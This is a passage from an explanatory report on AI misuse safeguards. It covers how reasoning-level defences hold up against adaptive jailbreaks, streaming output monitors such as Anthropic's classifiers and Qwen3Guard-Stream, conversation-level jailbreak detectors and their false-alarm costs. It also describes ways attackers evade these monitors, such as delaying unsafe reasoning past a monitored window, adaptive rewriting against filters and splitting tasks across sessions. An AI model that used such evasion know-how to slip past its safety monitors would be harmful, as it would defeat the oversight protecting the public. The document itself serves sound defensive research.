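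Model size is another reason for caution. The experiments with backtracking, DeepAlign, RECAP, Self-ReSET and SafeThink used open models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Many of them also started with weak safeguards, which left much room for improvement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues think stronger reasoners benefit more from Self-ReSET, but three models of similar size can't establish a trend. A larger model might be better both at noticing its own unsafe reasoning and at justifying it convincingly.

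### Attackers who know the defence

Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested whether backtracking holds up when an attacker with full access to the model tries to get around it. Their attack searches for added text that both draws out an unsafe answer and keeps the model from resetting. With backtracking, the attack succeeded 21% of the time against Llama and 27.5% against Gemma, compared with 73% and 82% without backtracking.

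But AutoDAN, which does not account for resets, succeeded more often against both models with backtracking, at 37% and 60%. An informed attacker could use AutoDAN instead, so the lower figures understate the risk. Zhang, Chi and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested are far from adequately robust.

Two attacks tested whether models trained with RECAP would still correct flawed reasoning. In the first, the attacker replaces the entire reasoning trace, so the model can recover only in its final answer. The distilled Llama model still answered safely 98.1% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70.3% after DAPO. In the second, the attacker repeatedly tells the model to start over and puts the flawed reasoning back. After three rounds, 97.4% of answers were safe with RECAP, compared with 69.7% with DAPO.

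Both attacks used reasoning prepared in advance, much like RECAP's training material. GCG, which adjusts its text to the model it attacks, was more effective, lowering the share of safe answers to 88.1%. Requests disguised as programming tasks lowered it to as little as 78.9%. Peng and colleagues had not trained the model on GCG or the disguised requests, which an attacker would try first.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also gave DeepAlign a harder test. They trained a malicious copy of the defended model and searched for prompts that would push the original's hidden states towards those of the copy, in some runs at the same layers the defence had changed. The attack succeeded against Llama 3 on 2% to 7% of 100 requests, depending on the settings. The search took about three hours per request, which would deter casual users more than determined ones.

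The published results for Self-ReSET and SafeThink come mainly from existing jailbreak collections, so they give little idea of what an informed attacker could do. Such an attacker would probably look for unsafe reasoning that Self-ReSET's guard tends to miss. They would probably try to get past a version of SafeThink that watches only the first three steps by keeping the reasoning harmless until the fourth.

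## What can an output monitor catch while an answer is being written?

An output monitor is separate from the model, so a cover story that works on the model may not work on the monitor. It can stop the padlock answer at step three even if the model would have carried on. Its value depends on how early it recognises dangerous text and how many harmless answers it interrupts.

### Why an answer can be easier to judge than a request

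The crime-story request at turn 3 could have led to a tense scene with no usable detail, or to five working steps. A filter that reads only the request has to predict which will follow, while an output monitor can check the answer itself. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that public test sets and guard models disagree more about which requests are unsafe than about which answers are. The researchers suspect that some test designers let borderline requests through because the answer may still be safe, while others want to block them before an answer is written.

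An output monitor can also catch some forbidden requests that attackers have hidden by scattering the pieces through harmless-looking text. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, such attacks often become detectable when the model starts to answer, because it has to put the pieces back together.

But a filter sometimes catches more by checking the request than by checking the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, checked both. Two automated attacks, TAP and AutoDAN, each succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The open classifier LlamaGuard flagged 87% of the requests and 69% of the answers under TAP, but 67% of the requests and 81% of the answers under AutoDAN. Many attack prompts look suspicious in themselves, so a service has reason to check requests as well as answers.

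### Finished answers and streams

A monitor that waits for the finished answer gives one verdict on the whole text. A streaming monitor computes a score after every token, or every few tokens:

s_t = f(request, y_1, …, y_t)

Here y_1 to y_t are the tokens written so far. Some monitors leave out the request. The system stops the answer the first time s_t passes a threshold.

The streaming monitor checks each token before the rest of the answer is written, and it has many chances to be wrong. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000 at each token. If the errors were independent, the chance of cutting off a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would be 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The real figure would be lower because errors tend to cluster at neighbouring tokens, but a single false alarm can still end an answer.

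Training such a monitor is also difficult, because people usually label whole answers rather than individual tokens. Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team have worked around this in different ways.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. The team makes more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and adds ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, the company edits the list and generates new examples.

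One classifier reads the request and another reads the answer. Both are language models with further training. At every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. In simplified form, its training minimises

L = Σ BCE(y, p_t)

where y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. The sum runs over every token. Because the label covers text still to come, the classifier learns to forecast, and it can in principle stop an answer before the dangerous part. As training proceeds, the team gradually replaces p_t with the highest estimate so far, since in real use one high score ends the answer and the system can't take that back.

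An early version withstood thousands of hours of attacks by an estimated 183 active testers without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version cut the success rate of automated chemical-weapons jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, but running the model took 23.7% more compute.

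One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. In the padlock conversation, 128 tokens could easily hold the rest of step three and all of step four. Developers therefore need to test that the output stops when flagged, as well as that the classifier flags it.

### Reading the answer together with the request

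Anthropic's newer exchange classifier reads each batch of new tokens together with the request, so that it can catch answers written in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 2 such vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the older design. The exchange classifier's rate per attempt was less than half the older design's, but the counts are so small that chance could easily explain the difference. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute.

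Anthropic then brought the cost down by checking most traffic very cheaply. The first check is a linear probe, which computes

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of numbers inside the guarded model at token t, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. The guarded model has already computed h_t, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

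Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't set it off. Training also gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe, unlike the 2025 classifier, isn't penalised for treating a harmless opening as harmless when the answer turns dangerous later.

If the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. A high probe score only triggers this second check, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive without refusing many harmless requests.

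| Design | Compute, compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest gain. The last vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery. Most of the drop in refusal rate that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, didn't come from the new architecture, because the older design refused only 0.073% when rebuilt for this comparison. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage design, but outside experts found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

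These results give little information about how early the monitor acts. When Anthropic tested the probe on recorded jailbreaks, it counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the answer, even after the last dangerous step. Anthropic acknowledges that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream

The Qwen team did measure the delay for its streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open model available in three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters). The model has two classification heads, small output layers that produce a label instead of a word. One classifies the user's request once it is complete, and the other classifies each token of the answer. The labels are safe, unsafe and controversial. The controversial label covers content that some services would allow, so each service can decide how strict to be.

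To get labels for single tokens, Zhao and colleagues begin with answers that already have a label as a whole:

1. They cut an unsafe or controversial answer after each token in turn and have several language models continue from the cut.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version of the monitor that reads finished answers, judges the results. An opening is suspect if at least 85% of its continuations are unsafe or controversial.
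3. A larger model judges the opening alone, without guessing what follows. This clears openings that are harmless in themselves but that models tend to continue badly.
4. The first token that fails both checks marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones receive the label of the whole answer.

Qwen3Guard-Stream thus learns to recognise where harm begins, whereas Anthropic's 2025 classifier learns to predict it.

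Judging without the rest of the answer reduces accuracy only slightly. On English answers, the four-billion-parameter streaming version has an average F1 score of 81.8, compared with 83.7 for the finished-answer version. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) with the share of unsafe answers caught (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A good average doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users, and it doesn't rule out serious gaps. For example, the monitor missed many unsafe reasoning traces in the Self-ReSET team's check.

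To measure the monitor's delay, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. Its first flag came in that sentence 86% of the time. If each padlock step were one sentence, the flag would usually come during step three, but possibly after its crucial detail. In 569 further examples that included the model's reasoning, the monitor caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. A delay matters less in hidden reasoning, as long as the flag comes before the answer.

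The monitor reads each token once, so its processing time grows almost in proportion to the answer's length. Zhao and colleagues compared this with rerunning Qwen3Guard-Gen on the whole text after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token answer, the repeated runs read 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the answer.

### Why most alarms will be false

The service in the earlier example handles a million conversations a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Suppose 100 of those conversations are harmful and the monitor catches 95% of them.

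- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 95 of the monitor's alarms, out of about 1,095 (8.7%), are correct, even though its error rates look excellent. Harmless conversations are so common that the tiny share it wrongly flags outnumbers all the harmful ones.

Halting automatically can still make sense. A human reviewer would usually be too late to make the decision, and automatic halting interrupts one harmless conversation in a thousand, with most of those users losing only an answer. That is a small loss if the 95 true alarms concern biological weapons. If they concern picking padlocks, it is harder to justify interrupting ten harmless users, such as novelists, to stop one burglar.

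People need to review alarms before the company acts against users, because banning everyone who set off an alarm would ban more than ten innocent people for each guilty one. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 91 hours. A second automatic check can shorten the queue. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones, about 90 true and 10 false alarms remain to review, provided the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

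False positive rates this low are hard to verify. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested monitors on 300 harmless answers, and some monitors flagged none of them. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in the example. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need roughly 3,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. Anthropic's refusal rate is more informative because the company measured it over a month of real traffic.

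### What independent tests found

Anthropic doesn't offer its classifiers as a product for other systems, so outsiders can't test them separately. Several teams have tested the monitors that are available.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested ways to detect harmful requests in early 2025, including simply asking a general model whether each request was harmful or benign. GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful requests, whether direct or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. LLM Guard, a specialised product, caught about 80% of the disguised requests but almost none of the direct ones, so it was probably detecting the style of a jailbreak rather than the harm. The general models also answered many requests that they had classified as harmful, up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. A separate check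 can therefore help even if the same model does it.

By 2026, specialised monitors had caught up at judging content. Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems from 17 developers, partly by testing them on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers. No system caught significantly more harmful answers than the five in this table.

| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Seconds per answer |
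|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B, general | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2, general | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 |

These results come from complete answers to clear-cut requests, with no multi-turn attacks, so the monitors would probably do worse on a real stream. Their false positive rates also differ much more than their catch rates. In the base-rate example, Ministral's 6.9% false positive rate would mean about 69,000 false alarms.

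*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a much larger weakness in Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, which judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, many of which presented the request as business or research. The model may have overfitted to the public prompts. But one of Young's published examples is a question about what protects against social engineering, which a filter could reasonably allow, so the drop may partly reflect how hard it is to judge an ambiguous request without the answer. The same model caught 94.9% of harmful requests in a test by Waibl and colleagues, who left out borderline requests.

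Young also found that two of the ten guard models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. These percentages are approximate because he used an automated search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. Users wouldn't normally receive a guard model's text, but software that looks for the word "unsafe" may treat its absence as approval. The software should treat anything other than a valid verdict as a failed check. Monitors that output a score, such as Anthropic's probe and Qwen3Guard-Stream, can't fail this way because they don't write text.

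Xin and colleagues tested whole pipelines, in which a filter checks both the request and the answer, using 417 harmful requests and a range of published jailbreaks. Nearly every attack method could be detected by at least one of their six filters, but this is limited reassurance because one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request in a separate test. In that test, LlamaGuard caught 96% of the undisguised harmful requests and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's o3 caught 99% and flagged 14%. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so the false positive rates would be lower in ordinary use.

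Xin and colleagues also conclude that the final answer of a multi-turn Crescendo attack remains detectable. Their figures support this for o3 but not for LlamaGuard. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o 43% of the time. O3 flagged 39% of the final answers, but LlamaGuard flagged only 11%, so it must have missed about three-quarters or more of the harmful ones.

OpenAI's moderation filter did much worse against an attack that could adapt to it. When TAP could keep rewriting its prompt until the answer also passed the filter, its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, not far below the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. The adapted attack needed 3.4 rounds on average instead of 2. This preliminary test used one filter and one small model, but it suggests that a service shouldn't let the same user keep trying after repeated alarms.

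### Stopping an answer is only part of recovery

If a monitor cuts off instructions for opening a padlock during step three, it can't take back what a burglar has already read, and the partial answer stays in the model's context unless the system removes it. If the monitor stops a novelist's scene by mistake, the novelist is left with half a scene and no safer version of it.

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream combined with CARE, a method that holds back the latest 40 tokens. When the monitor raises a flag, the system deletes this text and prompts the model to reflect on the problem and rewrite the passage, up to five times. With Qwen3-4B, the share of safe answers on a jailbreak test rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and a quality score rose from 50.0 to 66.4. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. When the model reasoned before answering, the share of safe answers rose only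 to 72.0%, and the wait was about 101 tokens.

As with backtracking, the buffer helps only if the flag comes in time, which here means within 40 tokens. The experiment had no version that stopped at the flag without rewriting, so it can't show how much safety the rewriting added. Stopping might have prevented as many unsafe answers, but it would not have given the user a usable answer.

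## Can a classifier that reads the whole conversation detect a failure in time?

At turn 4 of the padlock conversation, a conversation-level classifier can connect the request for a simpler step four with the neighbour's shed, but by then the user has all five steps. To prevent the harm, the classifier has to make the connection by turn 3.

### Evidence spread over several messages

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, by Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler, lists several ways a harmful conversation can consist of harmless-looking messages. The user may split a harmful goal into questions that each seem innocent, or hold a harmless discussion and then ask the model to rewrite it as something dangerous. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes from such attacks that a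 detector has to reason over the dialogue history.

Weak evidence also accumulates. Suppose an attacker is twice as likely as a harmless user to send each of five messages. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, an attacker is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to send all five. But if one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the chance that this one is an attack is still only about 0.3%. That is too low to justify interrupting the user, so the detector needs stronger evidence or much more of it.

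Statisticians call the general task quickest change detection: noticing as soon as possible that a stream of observations has changed, while rarely raising a false alarm. A standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ_t)

Here ℓ_t is positive if the newest observation fits the changed state better than the normal state, and negative if it fits worse. Ordinary messages bring the total back to zero, while a run of slightly suspicious ones raises it until it sets off the alarm.

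*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied a version of CUSUM to a related problem, finding the point in an answer where a model starts to make things up. Among the cases it caught, the CUSUM method needed 11 to 13 tokens to detect the change, compared with 31 for a simple method that judged each token separately at the same false-alarm rate. A jailbreak has far fewer messages than an answer has tokens, so the gain in detecting jailbreaks could be smaller.

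### What counts as "in time"

A conversation-level detector computes a risk score p_t after each turn t, using everything up to that point. The system raises an alarm at the first turn where the score reaches a threshold τ:

t_alarm = min{t : p_t ≥ τ}

Lowering τ brings the alarm forward in some attacks and also sets it off in more harmless conversations.

To measure timing, researchers have to know when the model complied. *SafeDream* (2026) calls this turn the compliance point, c, and measures how many turns before it the alarm comes. In the padlock conversation c is 3, so an alarm at turn 2 has a lead of one turn, and an alarm at turn 4 is one turn late. The *SafeDream* detector reads each user message before the model answers it, so an alarm at turn 3 could still stop the model from giving the five steps.

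Many data sets don't record the turn at which the model complied. Hu and colleagues note that some data sets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user attempted one, while others require that the model produced forbidden content. If a user asks for something dangerous and the model refuses, an alarm is correct under the first definition and false under the second. If the model complies at turn 3 and the alarm comes at turn 6, the alarm is correct under both, although the user has had the dangerous answer for three turns. A detector can therefore have a high detection rate even if it recognises attacks mainly from the forbidden content the model has already produced.

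### Small error rates add up

False alarms accumulate over turns as they do over tokens in a streaming monitor. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and the errors are independent, the share of harmless 20-turn conversations with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep this share at 1%, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.05%. In practice the errors are related, because the detector rereads much of the same history each turn. A novelist's plot that looks suspicious at turn 5 will probably still look suspicious at turn 6. The share could be from 1% to 20%, depending on how strongly the errors are related.

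A developer can calibrate the threshold on whole conversations instead of guessing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a monitor of reasoning quality in long dialogues. It uses the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of unchanged dialogues with any alarm within a fixed limit. The paper counts a signal as an early warning only if it precedes the alarm for falling accuracy in the same dialogue, keeps its false-alarm rate, and does both across several models.

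### A guarantee about missed attacks

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead sets the threshold by limiting the share of attacks that get through. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns almost any score into a decision rule with a known limit on one kind of error.

The developer collects n attack conversations and marks the last turn in each where the system could have stopped without showing the user anything unsafe. The developer also chooses γ, the share of attacks to stop in time. *Conf-Guard* then finds the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1) × γ of the collected attacks in time. With 60 attacks and γ = 0.9, (n + 1) × γ is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold has to stop at least 55 of them. In use, the system holds back each answer until it has a score, and ends the conversation if the score crosses the threshold.

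The reason this works is a simple argument about ranks. Each attack has some threshold that is only just strict enough to stop it in time. Line up the 60 collected attacks and one new attack from the easiest to stop to the hardest. If the new attack comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be in any of the 61 places. The chosen threshold covers at least the first 55, so the chance of stopping the new attack in time is at least 55/61, or about 90.2%. In general:

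P(the system stops the attack in time) ≥ γ

The argument requires the conversations to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Turns within a conversation can still depend on one another, so an attacker may change tactics partway through. The developer must also choose the scoring method without looking at the collected attacks. The probability is an average over possible collections of attacks as well as over new attacks, so an unlucky collection can give a threshold that stops less than the promised share of new attacks.

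The theorem does not limit false alarms. A system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it, and *Conf-Guard* has to do this when it has too few attacks. With 15 attacks and γ = 0.95, the threshold would have to stop 16 × 0.95 = 15.2 attacks out of 15, so only a rule that blocks everything meets the requirement. For a 99% guarantee, any other rule requires at least 99 attacks.

Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet outside a laboratory. A developer can draw testers at random from a pool, as the paper suggests, but real attackers don't come from that pool, and they invent new methods. When Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the promised share held in most cases but not all.

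The number of harmless conversations the system interrupts depends on the score. The researchers combined an existing safety classifier with a measure of how unusual the newest text is relative to text from harmless conversations. They tested the combination on attacks by a language model using 13 strategies and on attacks written by people. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded when each detector stopped 5% of harmless conversations. In the "compliant" rows, the researchers had instructed the target model to put compliance ahead of safety.

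| Attacks and target model | *Conf-Guard* | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, Gemini | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| Written by people, compliant Gemini | 47.2% | 56.2% |
| Automated, Gemini | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Automated, compliant Gemini | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Automated, GPT | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Automated, compliant GPT | 3.4% | 3.8% |

The human-written attacks were much harder to stop, perhaps partly because the harmless conversations in those two tests were real. Real conversations vary more than generated ones, which may force a looser threshold. A 5% error rate is also high for a general service. In the earlier example of a million conversations a day, the classifier would interrupt about 50,000 harmless ones.

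Giving a classifier the whole conversation doesn't help if it hasn't learned how to use it. *Conf-Guard* takes most of its signals from the newest turn, but it also tests another classifier, Llama Guard 3, with and without the earlier turns. With the history, Llama Guard 3 let more attacks through in 9 of 12 comparisons. For automated attacks on Gemini, the share it let through rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that an innocent-looking history can make an unsafe answer look harmless.

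### Learning how messages relate

Hu and colleagues trained a detector for long conversations. It avoids comparing every token with every other token, because the computation this requires grows quickly with the length of the conversation. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, so a full comparison involves 6,144² pairs, or about 38 million, in each layer of the model. Comparing tokens only within their own message reduces this to 24 × 256² pairs, or about 1.6 million.

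The detector works in two stages. The first stage reads each message separately and produces a summary of 768 numbers, along with more detailed representations of its tokens. The second stage compares the summaries, so it can detect escalation or a return to a subject the model had refused. It can also look back at particular words in any message. It then gives one probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

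The team trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. Some of the harmless test conversations were designed to resemble attacks, for example by growing steadily more complex.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same detector, averaging the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
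| Claude Opus 4.7, as a judge | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Overall, the two-stage detector classified 95.0% of the conversations correctly. The second row is the most informative comparison because both versions read messages in the same way. Averaging the summaries lowered detection by about 16 percentage points, so the relationships between messages help the detector. Its lead over Claude is less certain to hold in other settings because it was trained on conversations from several of the same public collections as the test, although the team removed duplicates.

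None of these figures measures delay. Hu and colleagues define early detection as the first turn at which the score crosses the threshold, but their experiments give the detector the conversation up to the last user message and count one verdict, so the text can already contain unsafe answers. The 92.1% includes every jailbreak the detector recognises by the end, including any it would have recognised only after the model complied.

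A company could run the detector after every user message, but each check would have a 2.8% error rate. With five checks and independent errors, about 13% of harmless conversations would set off an alarm. The company would need to set a new threshold on complete runs and measure again how many attacks the detector catches. The detector also keeps only the latest 24 messages, so it can't use clues from earlier ones.

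### Current message or accumulated history?

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, by Qiu and Li (2026), compares the two kinds of input directly. The researchers first trained a model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that harmful texts end up near other harmful texts and harmless texts near harmless ones. They then grouped each kind into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new text gets the score

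p = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

where d_h is the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_b is the distance to the nearest harmless one, and T controls how sharply the score reacts to the difference. The closer the text is to a harmful prototype, the higher the score.

The conversation test used 896 replayed sets of user messages, some harmful and some harmless. In the harmful ones, attackers had spread coded instructions over several turns. A conversation counted as blocked if the detector flagged it at any turn.

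| What the detector read | Correct verdicts | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 77.2% | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 4.2% | 22.0% |

Reading the conversation history reduced both false alarms and missed detections, but the detector still flagged 72 of the 328 harmless conversations. That is more than one in five, too often for a general chat service to interrupt its users. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because almost half of these harmless conversations deliberately included harmful or toxic words. The accuracy figures also overstate how well the detector works, because about 63% of the conversations were harmful. A detector could therefore be right 63% of the time by flagging everything, as a conventional classifier in the same test did.

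More history improved detection here but made it worse in the tests of Llama Guard 3, probably because Qiu and Li trained their detector on complete prompts and set its threshold on them. Accumulated messages resemble a complete prompt more than a single fragment in code does. The experiment covers just one type of attack and contains only user messages, so it measures the detection of attempts. It can't show whether the model complied, or how many turns before compliance the alarm came.

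### Forecasting the tipping point

Forecasting a model's next answer would give a system more time than scoring what the model has already written. Two physicists at George Washington University have proposed a formula for such forecasts. The journal *Patterns* published their study in October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. The details below come from the preprint by Johnson and Huo (2026), *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*.

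The method compares three lists of numbers from inside the model. C is the average internal representation of the conversation so far. B is the average for six examples of desirable text, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for six undesirable examples, such as "The Earth is flat". The main quantity is

x = C · (D − B)

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so x is positive when the conversation lies more in the direction of D than of B. In that case Johnson and Huo predict undesirable text straight away. If x is negative, the model starts with desirable text, but that text joins the context and can itself shift the balance. The predicted number of desirable sentences or phrases before the shift is approximately

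n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (C − B))

For example, if each list has only two numbers, with C = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5), then x is −0.11, the denominator is −0.08 and the exponential is about 0.73, so n* is about 1. The model would write one desirable sentence and then tip into undesirable text. If the denominator were positive and x negative, the formula would predict that the model stays with desirable text.

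Johnson and Huo tested whether the formula could tell an immediate shift from a delayed one, using three loaded questions and seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. It was right in 19 of 21 cases. They compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but most shifts in such tests are immediate. In their earlier test of six models, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always predicting an immediate shift would have been right in 13. The method can also misclassify harmless sentences that contain a negation, because the representation of "The Earth is not flat" lies close to undesirable text such as "The Earth is flat".

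The seven models are GPT-2 and other older open models that lack the safety training of current assistants. Johnson and Huo can't compute their formula for commercial chatbots, because it needs the models' internal representations. For those systems, they cite published results on harmful answers, which show patterns one would expect from the theory. They report no false-alarm rate for ordinary conversations, which a company would need to know before using the formula as a monitor.

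A separate analysis by Johnson and Huo is more directly relevant to conversation-level detection. It covers 207,443 chatbot answers to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was the strongest predictor of an undesirable next answer, while conversation length had almost no predictive value. Because the analysis uses other researchers' labels for the messages, it doesn't test the formula's account of what happens inside the model. It suggests that a detector should track a conversation's content and give little weight to its length.

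### Beyond a single conversation

When a model complies with the first message, a classifier has no earlier conversation to draw on. This happened in three of the four jailbreaks in *ADVERSA*.

Criminals have also split malicious work across sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, citing research by Cisco's security group Talos. A classifier that reads each conversation separately can't connect requests from different conversations. The company would have to link the conversations on an account, and an attacker could still spread the work across several accounts.

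Linking a user's conversations makes a false alarm more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and the errors are independent, a user with 200 conversations a year has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A company that acts on accounts therefore can't treat one alarm as grounds for suspicion, and needs to set its threshold using whole account histories.

The larger problem is privacy. One conversation may reveal a health problem, but a year of them may also reveal the user's legal troubles, finances and relationships. The company has to keep some record of these conversations to compare new messages with old ones, and a reviewer who checks an alarm may have to read conversations that have nothing to do with it. Storing only risk scores would expose less, but if each fragment of a split task gets a low score, the scores won't show that the fragments belong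 together. A company could limit the exposure by linking conversations only for the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons, and by deleting the records after a short time, although a patient attacker could wait until they were deleted.

Close monitoring may also drive some people away from monitored services. Johnson and Huo point out that doctors, lawyers and others with confidential matters have reasons to use models that run offline on their own devices. No company classifier reads those conversations.

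## What should the system do once it has detected a failure?

If the system detects a failure at step three of the padlock answer, it could cut the text off, replace it with a harmless scene or close the conversation. The choice depends on how much harm each response can still prevent, and on how it would affect a novelist who set off a false alarm.

### Seven responses compared

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves in place | Cost to a wrongly flagged user |
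|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the answer off | The rest of the answer | The text already sent, which also stays in the context | Half an answer |
| Retract the answer | Further reading, unless the user saved a copy | Whatever the user remembers or copied | A finished answer disappears |
| Answer safely in part | The dangerous detail | General information, and the chance to ask for more | Less detail than the user needed |
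| Remove the unsafe text from the context | Its influence on later answers | The user's own copy | The model can't follow references to the missing text |
| Move to another model | Further answers from the model that failed | The user's copy and usually the context | A slower, weaker or unfamiliar model |
| End the conversation | Further turns in that chat | The user's copy, and the option of a new chat | A lost thread of work or talk |
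| Call a person | Nothing immediately | Everything, until the person acts | A stranger or relative learns something private |

Most of these responses work best in combination. If the system cuts the padlock answer off at step three, it should also remove the partial answer from the context, because unsafe text there can influence later answers. It can then give the novelist a scene without working instructions. But the model may write the steps again if the request stays in the context. A conversation-level classifier also needs the deleted steps to interpret turn 4, so the system could keep a copy that only the classifier can access.

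The system should also take into account how likely the alarm is to be correct. Let p be that probability, B the harm a response prevents if the alarm is correct, and C its cost to the user if the alarm is false. The expected benefit is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Suppose a safe partial answer has B = 60 and C = 1, while ending the conversation has B = 70 and C = 20. In the earlier example, where 8.7% of the monitor's alarms are correct, the expected benefit is about 4.3 for the partial answer and about −12 for ending the conversation. If further evidence raises p to 80%, ending the conversation has a slightly higher expected benefit, 52 compared with 47.8. A system can therefore begin with a mild response and escalate as evidence accumulates.

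### Answering safely in part

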